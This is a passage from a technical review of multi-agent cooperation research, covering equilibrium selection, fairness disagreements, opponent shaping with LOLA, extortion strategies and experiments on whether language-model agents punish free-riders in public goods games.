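The Classifier Norm Model helps a group agree but does not steer it toward a good agreement. Other researchers have built welfare into their methods, which then require more information.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) starts from existing learning rules for one-round games. In one of these, log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to (1/ε) to the power of the reward, where ε is the rate of mistakes. When ε is 0.1, an action worth 1 point more is ten times as likely. As ε shrinks, the agent becomes almost certain to pick the best reply.

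In a stag hunt, log-linear learning leads to the risk-dominant outcome because it favours the outcome with the highest potential. The potential is a single function that changes by the amount any player gains or loses when only that player changes action. In Skyrms's game, if the potential is 0 when one player hunts stag and the other hare, joint hare has a higher potential than joint stag, because the player who switches gains 3 by moving to joint hare and only 1 by moving to joint stag.

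Under a rule by Jason Marden and colleagues, the outcome that lasts as experiments become rare is instead the one with the highest total reward, provided that every subgroup can influence the rest. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its last action, apart from rare experiments, and a discontent one picks at random. After a change, an agent whose reward is *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *r*). At an ε of 0.01, that is 63% for a reward of 0.9 and 10% for a reward of 0.5. The chance that all *n* agents become content together is ε raised to the power of *n* minus their total reward, so it is highest for the outcome with the highest total.

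That outcome need not be an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rule would select mutual cooperation even though each agent could gain by defecting. The rule works because the agents follow it, but an owner could do better by giving her own agent a different one. A third rule avoids this problem by selecting the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward, provided the game has an equilibrium in which players do not randomise.

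Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to Markov games. In each state, their algorithm estimates the long-run value of every combination of actions, then applies the chosen rule as if those values were the payoffs of a one-round game. They tested this on a two-stage stag hunt in which each player earned 3.75 in total if both hunted stag in both stages, and 1 per stage if both hunted hare. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning moved towards hare and Marden's rule moved towards stag. Because the payoffs were the same, a failure to coordinate may reflect the learning rule as much as the game.

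The method requires every agent to observe what all the others do and estimate a value for each combination of actions. With 16 agents and eight actions each, there are about 280 trillion combinations in every state. The method's guarantees apply only in the very long run, with no bound on how long the agents take.

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses punishment more directly. For each subset of agents whose goals it tries to satisfy, its algorithm trains joint policies as if the agents were a team. It then ranks all the policies by welfare. Starting with the highest-ranked policy, it calculates how much each agent could gain by deviating if all the others did everything they could to limit that gain. If no agent could gain more than a small margin, the algorithm adds those punishments to the policy and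 returns it. Otherwise it tries the next policy.

The example is a road junction with four cars. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, which aim to cross before it. The blue car's goal is to cross before the black car while staying a car length ahead of the green and orange cars. If the black car waited, the other three could succeed, but the blue car's goal leaves a gap behind it, and the others cannot stop the black car from entering that gap. The algorithm therefore rejects the plan in which the black car waits and finds one in which the black and blue cars succeed.

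Over ten runs, the search met an average of 49% of the cars' goals, close to the 50% that this plan allows. A step-by-step method, which worked backwards from the end and picked the best equilibrium at each step, met 45%, and ordinary Q-learners met 11%. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the blue car keep its distance, the search met 55%, the step-by-step method 4% and the Q-learners 12%. The step-by-step method may do badly because it always continues with the best equilibrium, so players can't threaten deviators with a worse one.

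The search can also miss plans that work. In the version without the distance rule, three cars could succeed if the blue one waited in the middle of the junction for the two behind it, but the algorithm did not consider that plan. The check also covers only one deviating agent at a time, and the punishers do whatever hurts the deviator most, however much it hurts them too. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but its threats may not be credible. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem by rewarding punishers.

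| Method | What it assumes | What it aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier Norm Model | All agents see every sanction, recognise it as one, and receive the bonus | Agreement on some norm, good or bad |
| Marden's rule, as Zhang and colleagues extend it | All agents see every action and follow the same rule | The highest total reward, in the very long run |
| Search by Jothimurugan and colleagues | One designer knows every agent's goal, trains them all and can restart a simulator from any state already visited | A high-welfare Nash equilibrium, not necessarily the best |

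*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less coordination, because it only changes how each agent values uncertainty about its partners. Each agent evaluates its strategies as if its partners might behave somewhat worse than expected. A free-rider depends entirely on others' work, so this pessimism gives it a reason to contribute. For two-player games with a shared reward and a private cost of effort, Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion rules out every equilibrium in which the players' costs differ by more than a given amount.

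In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target and each bears the cost of its own effort. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the force needed. The two would do best if each supplied 40%, which they do when they are moderately risk-averse. If they are too risk-averse, they push too hard. But equal costs do not guarantee a good outcome, since costs are also equal when both players do nothing. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the risky choice, so a player who doubts its partner has a reason to hunt hare.

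### When players disagree about what is fair

These methods treat total welfare as the goal, which is uncontroversial in a stag hunt because all players prefer the same outcome. But in Allelopathic Harvest, half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that most research on cooperation has avoided such cases by using games with one obvious cooperative outcome.

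Their simplest example is a version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both concerts are equilibria, and a different principle favors each. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which has the highest product of payoffs, another standard measure of a fair bargain. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial principle would favor the coin. Impartial principles also rule out some outcomes. For example, none would favor payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. Reasonable principles can still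 disagree in other cases, which Stastny and colleagues call normative disagreement.

Punishment becomes dangerous when agents have learned to expect different outcomes. Suppose two companies train agents separately, one to maximise the total payoff and the other to avoid inequality. The first agent chooses Bach and the second Stravinsky, and each expects the other to match its choice. Each sees the other break the rule it has learned, and punishes by refusing to go along with the other's choice.

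An earlier draft by some of the same researchers, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, measured the damage. They used a form of tit-for-tat that learns a cooperative policy and a punishing one, and switches to punishment when the partner deviates. Each result averages 40 training runs:

| Pairing of separately trained agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
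|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, neither player was trying to exploit the other, and either would have been better off giving in. The ability to punish, which protects such agents from defectors in a prisoner's dilemma, here eliminated the whole gain from cooperating. Agents can also disagree without having been given different principles. With LOLA, a method in which each learner takes account of how its partner learns, agents from the same training run earned 2.69 and 1.34 on average. Agents from different runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70, because each run had settled on its own way of cooperating.

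Stastny and colleagues recommend agents that can follow more than one norm. In the draft, each agent announces which principles it accepts before play begins. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared principle at random. Otherwise they fall back on a default with payoffs of about 1.0 and 0.3. Two flexible agents can expect payoffs of roughly 3 and 1.5. In the 2021 paper, agents that could adapt in this general way cooperated significantly more.

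However, each player gains by insisting on one principle when the other is flexible. If the second player accepts either principle, the first does better to insist on maximising the total, which brings 4 instead of 3. If the first accepts either, the second does better to insist on equality, which brings 2 instead of 1.5. The incentives resemble those of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. An owner who expects flexible partners has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but if both owners do so, their agents end up with the default.

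## Can agents learn to make each other cooperate?

A learning-aware agent treats its partner as a learner whose future behaviour depends on the rewards the partner gets now. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, it takes into account what it gains later when punishment changes a defector's behaviour. If it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the partner's own learning should gradually favour cooperation. In this approach, called opponent shaping, the agent uses rewards and punishments to teach its partner while still trying to maximise its own payoff.

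### How LOLA changes the learning rule

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of two agents' policies. V¹(θ¹, θ²) is agent 1's expected discounted reward when the agents play those policies, and V² is agent 2's. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, changes its parameters in the direction that would most increase its reward if its partner's policy stayed the same:

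change in θ¹ = α ∇₁V¹

Here α is the step size, and ∇₁V¹ is the gradient, the list of rates at which V¹ rises with each parameter in θ¹.

A LOLA learner instead tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its reward after the partner has taken one naive learning step. That step is Δθ² = η ∇₂V², where η is the partner's step size and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ². To a first approximation, this adds one term to the rule:

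change in θ¹ = α ∇₁V¹ + αη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

∇₂V¹ measures how agent 1's reward changes when its partner's policy changes. ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in agent 1's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. The ᵀ arranges ∇₂V¹ so that the two can be multiplied. Their product measures what agent 1 gains by influencing its partner's next learning step.

A small example comes from subtracting 2 from every payoff in Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Each player then gets 0 from mutual defection and 1 from mutual cooperation, and each act of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. In this example, the partner cooperates with probability *y* in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability *p* after the partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. In the long run, agent 1 averages *y*(2 − *p*) a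 round and the partner averages *y*(2*p* − 1).

When *y* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, a naive agent 1 has a gradient of −0.5. It lowers *p* because returning favours reduces its payoff and it treats *y* as fixed. LOLA adds a term, η × (2 − *p*) × 2, which is 0.84 when η is 0.3. The total is then +0.34, so a LOLA learner raises *p*, which gives its partner a stronger reason to cooperate.

But the LOLA learner does this only as far as it profits. In this example, both agents would stop changing only where *p* is 0.5 and *y* is 0.9. Agent 1 averages 1.35 a round there, and its partner averages 0, no more than it would get from mutual defection.

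Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same incentives. On the scale used here, an agent's average payoff per round was:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent therefore earned more with LOLA whichever rule its partner used. A more elaborate version that assumes its partner uses LOLA scored slightly lower against a LOLA partner, at 0.83. In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA learners ended with policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, versus 21% for naive pairs.

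In these runs, the agents could read their partner's parameters and calculate gradients exactly, which agents built by rival companies could not do. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in the Coin Game, where half the coins an agent collects are its own colour if it picks up every coin it can reach. For LOLA agents, the share was about 80% when they knew their partner's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters from the partner's behaviour.

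LOLA also assumes a naive partner, even when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour arrogant, since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself. According to *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018), LOLA can fail because both agents act as if the other will comply.

### Extortion

The LOLA learner in the small example played a strategy close to one that game theorists already knew. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts how William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including extortion, that let a player enforce a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs using only the result of the previous round.

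With the payoffs above, suppose an agent cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Over a long game, it then cooperates 5/7 as often as its partner, whatever the partner does:

| Partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| Half the time | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The extorter gets three times as much as its partner in every case, a ratio called the extortion factor. The partner can reduce the extorter's payoff only by reducing its own, so a partner that cares only about its own payoff does best by always cooperating. The extorter then earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy is tit-for-tat when the extortion factor is one.

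People have given in to extortion in some experiments but not in others. In an experiment described in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortionate computer programs earned more from human partners than generous programs did, provided the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extorters earned more than mutual cooperation would have paid. An earlier experiment found that extortion earned less than generosity. People may resist extortion more when they think a person is behind it, or that resisting could change the other player's behaviour.

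When two of these extorters play each other, they soon defect permanently and earn 0, because each sometimes answers cooperation with defection and neither ever answers defection with cooperation. But each faces a partner that returns 5/7 of the cooperation it receives. One more act of cooperation lowers an extorter's payoff by 1 and brings back, on average, 5/7 of an act worth 2, or 1.43. Extorters that can still learn therefore have a reason to cooperate more often, and if both do, extortion can turn into cooperation.

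The argument requires both agents to keep learning. An owner who could permanently fix her agent's strategy would gain by making it an extorter, as long as the other agent kept adapting. A stubborn agent has the same advantage over a flexible one when they disagree about what is fair.

### Why a mixed group helps

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) tested this path from extortion to cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, using a method that does not require knowing the partner's parameters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) divides shaping methods into two families. Methods in the first, such as LOLA, build the partner's learning rule into the agent's own. In the second, which includes the method of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent learns from experience how its actions change its partner.

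A naive partner repeatedly plays a batch of games and then updates its policy. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole sequence and updates its own policy only at the end, so its total reward includes what it earned after the partner changed. Since the partner learns from many games at once, an action in one game can affect its later behaviour in all of them. The method therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network with an earlier method that gave too much weight to the current game, the agents ended up defecting.

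The first experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started by always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, they became cooperative. In groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones learned to cooperate with each other. Groups with only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. The likely reason is that all of them update slowly, so none sees a partner learn from how it was treated, and none discovers that teaching a partner increases its own reward.

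This also helps explain LOLA's success. A LOLA learner simulates its partner taking a naive learning step, but starts from the partner's actual policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner is partly a naive learner and partly another shaper, so the learner's incentives are roughly those it would have in a mixed group. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the agents tried to extort each other and both did badly.

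In a two-player version of Clean Up, where agents can freeze each other for a while, learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to attack less. The naive partners were exploited, but they still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When two learning-aware agents played together, they shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less often than agents trained by those methods.

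### Learning from varied partners

In that work, the designers still decided which agents would learn quickly and which slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that one agent can do both. Each of their agents is a small neural network that remembers the game so far, so it can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its parameters. Training changes the parameters slowly between games. Other agents can extort the agent because it adapts quickly within a game, and through the slower training it can discover how to extort them.

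The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They faced another learning agent in half of their games and a simple program in the other half. The program had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the network learned to predict actions and rewards, and the agent chose its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds. Under both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training each led to defection instead:

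| Training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Varied partners, identity hidden | Cooperation |
| Varied partners, but agents are told whom they face | Defection |
| Only other learning agents as partners | Defection |

The second row is the most informative. An agent that knows its partner's strategy from the start doesn't have to work it out during the game. It can learn one response for each simple program and a separate one for other learners, so it never has to become adaptable enough for another agent to teach.

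Weis and colleagues then tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify a new partner's strategy and find the best response within a game. They froze this agent's parameters and trained a second agent against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative.

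The last step was less reliable under the standard training method. Pairs trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into defection. In the second step, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round with standard training but only about 0.9 with the predictive method. With the predictive method, it still earned more than its victim, but less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

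The experiment supports the claim that designers need not build a partner's learning rule into an agent or assign fast and slow learning to different agents. But agents still adapt faster within a game than they train between games, and the designers chose the random programs that made adaptation worthwhile. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could learn to cooperate in a similar way, since they also adapt to their context and train on varied material, but the experiment did not test any. It also relied on small networks treating a fixed 100 rounds much like an endless game. A more capable agent that kept count of the rounds might learn to defect near the end, and then progressively earlier.

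### Learners that differ only in speed

Cooperation can also emerge among agents with no foresight. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies agents described by two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperates (*p*, or reciprocity) and the probability of cooperating after the partner defects (*q*, or forgiveness). Each agent plays a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. All agents then adjust *p* and *q* slightly in the direction that would most raise their own average payoff if no other agent changed.

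Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. If the partner's *p* exceeds its *q* by *r*, one more act of cooperation brings *r* acts in return on average, worth *br*. Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if *r* is greater than *c*/*b*, which was one half in the main simulations and in the examples above.

Populations of 2,500 agents that started with random strategies ended up always defecting when all the agents learned at the same speed. When learning speeds varied widely but had the same average, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of defections. This brought payoffs nearly as high as the game allows.

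In both populations, everyone at first learned to cooperate less, because random strategies are no more likely to return cooperation than to reward defection. The fast learners soon became defectors. Slow learners that had begun with a high *p* were still near their starting point when most of their partners had stopped cooperating. Forgiving defectors lowered these agents' payoffs, so they learned to stop, but their *p* stayed high because there was almost no cooperation to return. Eventually nobody forgave, but enough agents still returned cooperation that cooperating earned more than defecting, and the rest of the population learned to cooperate too.

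Many of those slow learners were extorters in the sense above, because an agent with *q* near 0 and *p* between one half and one always takes more than its partner. As in the other experiments, the slow learners' conditional cooperation gave others a reason to cooperate, and cooperation spread once the agents could also learn from each other.

Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that the surviving variety mattered more than the speeds themselves. After forgiveness had collapsed, the mixed population still reached cooperation when they gave it a single, sufficiently low speed, but the uniform population did not when they gave it varied speeds. Varied speeds did help after cooperation had formed. In 500 simulations with random disturbances, the population with varied speeds always recovered full reciprocity, while the uniform one never did.

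The result needs a varied starting population, because slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists. Copies of one agent that all begin with the same strategy would have none to preserve. The agents also knew exactly how a small change in their strategy would affect their payoff against the entire population, and they could react only to a partner's last move. Cooperation was more common when *b* was large compared with *c*, and when the ratio was too low, no variation in learning speed helped. With only ten agents, results differed from run to run.

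### From pairs to groups

All of these experiments used games for two players, including the one with 2,500 agents. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, are an exception:

| Experiment | Players in each game |
|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 2 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 2 |
| Weis and colleagues | 2 |
| Wolfe and Plotkin | 2 at a time, in populations of 10 to 2,500 |
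| Souly and colleagues | 3 to 5 |

In a public goods game, one agent's reply has less effect on each partner as the group grows. With the usual endowment of 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6, a free-rider in a pair gains 4 tokens a round and loses 16 if its partner stops contributing. In a group of four, a free-rider gains 12 and loses only 8 if one other player stops. A single teacher in a group of four therefore can't make free-riding unprofitable by withholding its contribution, however strictly it does so. Two teachers can, but a group of ten needs six and a group of a hundred needs 62.

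The path from extortion to cooperation begins when one agent discovers that it can make a naive learner cooperate. But in the four-player game, a lone agent can't do this by withholding its own contributions. It could if each contributed token returned more than half a token to every member, or if it could fine the free-rider directly.

Extortion is possible in groups, but in a weaker form. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, proved that one player can fix the ratio between its own gains and the combined gains of all the others. A larger group or a higher multiplier on contributions makes it more likely that this ratio has an upper limit. The strategy controls only the others' total, so one of them may still gain by free-riding at the expense of the rest.

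In larger groups, it is also harder for a learner to tell whether its own choice caused the teacher's response. Suppose a teacher contributes only when everyone else contributed in the last round. A learner's choice then affects the teacher only if all the remaining players contributed. If those players still choose at random, this happens a quarter of the time in a group of four and 0.4% of the time in a group of ten, so the learner gets almost no evidence that the teacher is responding to it. If the teacher instead responds to the average contribution, each learner affects the teacher's choice only slightly. LOLA's formula extends to groups by adding one shaping term for each partner, but each term can be small and the agent has to estimate all of them.

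Souly and colleagues tested both families of shaping methods in four games with three, four and five players. Total welfare was generally higher with one shaping agent among naive learners than with naive learners alone. But the advantage shrank as they added players, and they suspect the methods may not work well in very large groups. Higher welfare also didn't mean the gains were shared fairly, since the shaping agent trained by the second kind of method exploited the others in every three-player game.

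The effect of adding shaping agents depended on how many players had to cooperate. In a snowdrift game, where one player can clear the road for everybody, more shapers raised welfare because they made a naive learner clear it. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. It fell when most were, because the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

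Two other games, a stag hunt and a commons game, rewarded cooperation only if enough players joined in. With three players, two shapers coordinated, one cooperating while the other free-rode. They failed to coordinate when there were more players or more shapers. Difficulty depended on more than group size. The commons game needed three cooperators with either four or five players, and players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time with four players and 50% with five.

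## Do language-model agents punish free-riders?

A language-model agent can learn what a fine does from the rules of the game, while a reinforcement learner has to find out by trying it. The language model's training text also very probably includes many accounts of people who punish free-riders. It might therefore punish without the bonuses, envy penalties or built-in detectors that researchers gave to reinforcement learners. But the same text includes game theory, in which a selfish player leaves punishment to others.

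### When agents can reward as well as fine

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that group's members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens fining or rewarding each other. Each token spent took 3 from its target as a fine or gave its target 1 as a reward. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody fined anyone, and 40 if nobody contributed or fined anyone.

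The agents could not talk to each other, and their prompts gave the rules but no goal. Each agent saw its own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what the others had done, with the identity numbers reshuffled every round.

| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 86% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
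| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 92% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 83% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 77% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 53% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 66% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 11% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 44% | 51% | 0.08 |
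| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 24% | 69% | 0.60 |

Agents running Llama contributed as much as people did, but they punished only about six times for every hundred times they rewarded, while people punished more than they rewarded. Agents running o1-mini mostly free-rode, and 72% of the time they chose the group without sanctions, where nobody could fine them.

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models worse at cooperating, but these models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning. The researchers ran only o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its agents contributed more when they reasoned for longer. Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without extended reasoning also defect in one-shot games. The table's results are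 from early 2025, and all the models in it are now old.

The ratio of punishments to rewards does not measure how often agents fined each other, but their earnings give a rough idea. A reward moves a token between members, while each token spent on a fine reduces the group's total by 4. At their level of contribution, Llama's agents should have averaged 51.2 tokens a round, but they averaged 46.8. Under the rules of the game, only fines could explain the difference, which implies that each agent spent about one token per round on fines. GPT-4o's agents lost almost nothing to fines, earning 48.1 of a possible 48.2 tokens. Llama's ratio was therefore low mainly because its agents gave so many rewards.

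In the single run with o3-mini at high effort, the agents averaged 37.0 tokens, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined. By the same calculation, each agent spent between two and three tokens a round on fines, and the group lost more to fines than it gained from contributions.

The agents may also have fined little because there were few free-riders. In the groups of Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o agents, no agent gave 5 tokens or less. GPT-4o agents can punish readily in other settings. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports that, in a test of third-party punishment, those without assigned personalities punished every time.

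The threat of fines probably didn't keep Llama's contributions high. Its agents still gave 18.8 tokens when the researchers reduced the effect of a fine from 3 tokens to 1, and 18.5 when they instead tripled the price of a fine. Changing the multiplier to 1.2 or 2.5 also made almost no difference. Each check was a single run, but together they suggest that Llama's agents contributed out of a habit that depended little on the payoffs. No version of the experiment made sanctions unavailable to everyone, so it can't establish how much sanctions added to contributions.

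The agents also had to explain their decisions. In the groups where cooperation grew, about 31% of the explanations for fines and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. But agents couldn't retaliate against a particular punisher in the next round, because the identity numbers changed. The explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but they suggest that some agents brought in a familiar worry about revenge without checking whether it applied to the game.

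### Fining the wrong players

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft, directly compares games with and without fines. It uses the same four-player game and fines as Herrmann and colleagues. The players were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Parameters (billions) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Extra punishment per extra token contributed |
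|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Among people, fines raise final contributions in this game by about 12 tokens. Among language-model agents, fines lowered contributions slightly at every model size. At three sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment. The largest model's agents instead fined low contributors more, but they still did not contribute more when fines were available.

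Herrmann and colleagues found that people who punish cooperators often do so after somebody has fined them. Teo found almost no correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models already showed a strong tendency to punish cooperators in the first round, before any agent had been fined. Teo attributes this to agents reacting to whoever stands out most, who is often the highest contributor. That explanation does not fit the 7-billion-parameter model, whose agents fined low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game.

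The evidence against revenge is also weaker than it looks. Teo's printed prompt for the fining decision lists only the current round's contributions. If agents saw nothing else in later rounds, they had no record of earlier fines and could not have taken revenge for them.

Teo also tested whether the word "punishment" affected the agents, by calling the same sanction a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. When the prompt called it a punishment, agents contributed the most in the final round at three of the four model sizes and the least at the fourth. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost lowers contributions, not its name. The results do count against the idea that a harsh word discourages agents from cooperating. But the test did not vary the cost, and the name sometimes had a large effect. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 10.7 under "punishment" and 5.9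 under "points", a bigger difference than adding fines made at any model size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, agents who could charge "fees" contributed slightly more than agents with no sanctions.

Teo's main argument is that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associates with a type of game, then keeps to it whatever happens. The levels come from level-k theory, in which a level-0 player does not think about the others, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when given a continuation probability of 0.8 than when told there would be ten rounds. Yet it almost never reduced its contribution when told that the current round was the last.

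Teo treats the results on punishment separately from this theory, but they are consistent with it, since a fine can't discipline a player who sticks to one contribution level. There was also less for fines to correct, because the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, while contributions without fines fell by 0.91 tokens a round in the human data that Teo used.

Other models also show this difference. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of twelve models reproduced the human decline in contributions. It also concludes that costly punishment among the agents "inverts the institution it models". If agents keep contributing without fines, fines have no decline to stop and can only add costs.

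### Agents instructed to punish

Agents can punish free-riders accurately when a prompt tells them to. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues gave eight Llama-3-70B agents the strategies from Boyd and Richerson's model, including the easy-going cooperator and the moralist. The agents played a diner's dilemma, in which four people split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Ordering the expensive meal is defection because the other three pay most of the extra cost.

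The agents followed their assigned strategies almost perfectly. After each round, an agent could switch to the strategy of another randomly chosen agent. A formula set the chance of switching, which was 50% if both had earned the same and 95% if the other had earned 3 points more. The language model therefore carried out the strategies but did not control whether agents switched.

The researchers tested two starting mixtures of strategies, each with three settings for the fines. When a punishment cost the target three or six times as much as the punisher, the strategies that punish defectors displaced the one that defects until somebody punishes it. When the model set the amounts itself, the defecting strategy took over in both mixtures, in one of them by the second round. The researchers suggest that the model set the penalties too low.

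It is useful to distinguish recognising a defector from punishing one effectively, because an agent can do the first and still choose a fine too small to deter anyone. But each of the six conditions was run only once, with eight agents and ten rounds, so chance could have decided some of the results. In some runs, moralists and ordinary punishers kept replacing each other after the defectors had gone, because both earned the same when there was nobody left to punish. Sigmund expects a rule against non-punishers to erode in this way.

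### A manager with the power to punish

Punishment can also be one agent's job. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gave it to a manager in groups of five, with the usual 20 tokens and multiplier of 1.6. The manager saw what each agent contributed, while the others saw only the total. In every round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 from its target or gave it 3.

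Even a selfish manager has a reason to fine free-riders, as does a single designated punisher in a group of four. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by free-riding, so a 15-token fine is enough to deter it. Imposing the fine costs the manager 5 tokens, but the manager gets back 6.4 tokens if the agent then contributes fully.

Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 went from 16% cooperation to 100% once a manager could punish it. But the groups with managers could also talk, and talk had nearly the same effect without a manager:

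| Groups of a single model | Silent, no manager | Talking, no manager | Talking, with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.5% or 16%, in two experiments | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 62% | 56–76%, depending on how the group chose its manager |

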